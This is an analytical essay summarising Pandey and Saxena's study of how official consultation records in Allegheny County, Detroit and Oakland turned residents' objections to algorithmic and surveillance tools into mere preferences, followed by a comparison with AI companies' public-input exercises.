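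### How a record can lose a refusal

Public agencies differ from companies because voters can remove the people in charge and the law can require agencies to listen. Pandey and Saxena ask why people who take part in agencies' consultations still have so little effect, and they find the explanation in the records.

An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it counts meetings and attendance and sorts comments under headings, which it usually chooses before anybody has spoken. Suppose a city asks for comments on a plan for street cameras, using a form with sections for location, privacy and cost. A resident who thinks a camera points at her bedroom will find a section for her comment, but the form has no section for her neighbour's objection to having any cameras at all. An official may file his comment under privacy and treat it as a request for better safeguards.

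Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's work on how states simplify the societies they govern. It can happen without bad faith, and better facilitators or more detailed records would not fix it if the headings stayed the same. Collier's officials used a cruder version of the same power when they counted Native American voters who stayed at home as having voted for the 1934 Act.

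To test the idea, Pandey and Saxena read contracts, policies, evaluations, ordinances and other public documents from three places. They noted who spoke in each document, what words it used for people's contributions and where these appeared. They also compared the official texts with what community groups and reporters had recorded at the time to see what was missing.

### Allegheny County's family scores

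Since August 2016 the child welfare department of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help it respond to calls alleging that a child is at risk. The software gives the family a score for the risk of maltreatment. The county spent four years on a process that it considered a model of responsible AI, with a competitive tender, an ethical review and independent evaluations.

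In its published answers to common questions, the county says that "community engagement has been a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project. According to another document, the outside stakeholders were caseworkers and their managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents in the study names the families as participants. At the community meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters assured them it used only data the county already had.

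Other researchers did speak to affected families, who objected that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena could not find this objection in any official document, even as something the county had considered and rejected. According to the ethical review, it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate prediction available. That argument is reasonable if the county is going to score families anyway, but the families were questioning whether it should score them at all.

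The county adopted the tool and later evaluated it for accuracy and racial disparity. A separate study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. Caseworkers who also used their own judgment reduced this to 9 per cent. The documents don't record any influence by families on the results.

### Detroit's cameras

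Detroit police signed a contract for face recognition software in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups had spoken against the software at several council meetings.

On 29 September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty had told its members that the technology was racially biased and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit was using it on Black residents. Councilman James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring them justice.

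An elected councillor can legitimately weigh the wishes of crime victims, who are also constituents, against those of protesters. But Tate's answer did not address Petty's objection. She had asked why a mostly Black city should accept surveillance that whiter cities had rejected, and he treated her question as one preference about policing among others.

In 2021 the campaign won an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council can approve in a closed session. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope". Pandey and Saxena treat the ordinance as further evidence of the trap, though it also gave residents a procedure they had lacked in 2017.

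### Oakland's commission

Oakland's rules on surveillance technology began with a campaign against a surveillance centre at the city's port. In January 2016 the city created a volunteer Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a later ordinance, the council must consider the commission's recommendation before it approves any surveillance technology. It must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the plan safeguards civil liberties.

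Pandey and Saxena identify four differences from the other two places:

- The power to say no was in the law before anyone proposed a particular purchase.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove that it was harmful.
- The police had to report on it every year.

Allegheny County decided what participation meant and then produced the record of it. Oakland could not lawfully buy the equipment until the review had taken place, though the council can approve a purchase against the commission's advice.

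The ordinance was also hard to enforce. In 2021 campaigners, including the commission's chair, went to court because the police and the city attorney's office had not handed over documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to follow up on requests. The dispute in Oakland was now about whether the police would obey the law, rather than whether they would listen. That is an improvement for residents, because a judge can order the police to produce a document but can't make a council take an objection seriously.

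By 2021, twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed some version of these rules. Pandey and Saxena think other jurisdictions could copy the rules without repeating Oakland's years of campaigning. The missing documents suggest that those jurisdictions would also need to pay for staff.

### What the documents leave out

Pandey and Saxena did not interview anyone, so they cannot say what happened in the meetings. An Allegheny official may have argued unsuccessfully for the objection about poverty without any published evaluation recording it. Interviews could have revealed this, although officials might have remembered themselves as more sympathetic than they were.

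For Detroit, Pandey and Saxena take the exchange between Petty and Tate from a report by WDET, a local radio station. The reporter chose which sentences to quote, so the report is poor evidence that the council's own records turned Petty's refusal into a preference. On Oakland, the study has more detail about what the ordinance required than about the purchases it prevented, which would have been the best test of whether residents could refuse.

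All three cases come from the United States and involved well-organised opponents. Pandey and Saxena chose them for their differences rather than to represent American agencies in general. They say they would be proved wrong by a public AI system over which a well-designed workshop gave people real control without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed, but researchers have written far more about consultations that failed than about those that succeeded.

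### The case for asking

Elections and markets leave out many of the people whom AI affects. A Kenyan whose job application passes through an American model cannot vote for the American legislators who might regulate it and is not the developer's customer. OpenAI's study at least asked people in Kenya what they thought. In Anthropic's experiment, participants had equal votes regardless of income, whereas richer customers have more influence in a market. Families in Allegheny County could vote in local elections but had no recorded say in the tool that scored them.

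Public input also changed some decisions. Anthropic adopted a principle on disability and OpenAI revised its rules on political material, but these changes were small, and the companies chose which ones to make. Residents of Oakland and Detroit obtained new laws, a larger change, through years of campaigning that the cities had not invited.

Without a survey, a company's staff would most likely decide alone, so even a limited consultation is an improvement unless the company uses it to argue against regulation. Consultation may also encourage people to expect more. Two of the teams that OpenAI funded found that taking part in a discussion made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

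The companies were also fairly open about how they used people's views. Huang and colleagues published the votes and gave examples of statements they left out, and OpenAI released its data and described proposals it had rejected. Critics can use this material to argue that the companies chose badly. The Allegheny documents give the number of meetings but very little of what people said in them.
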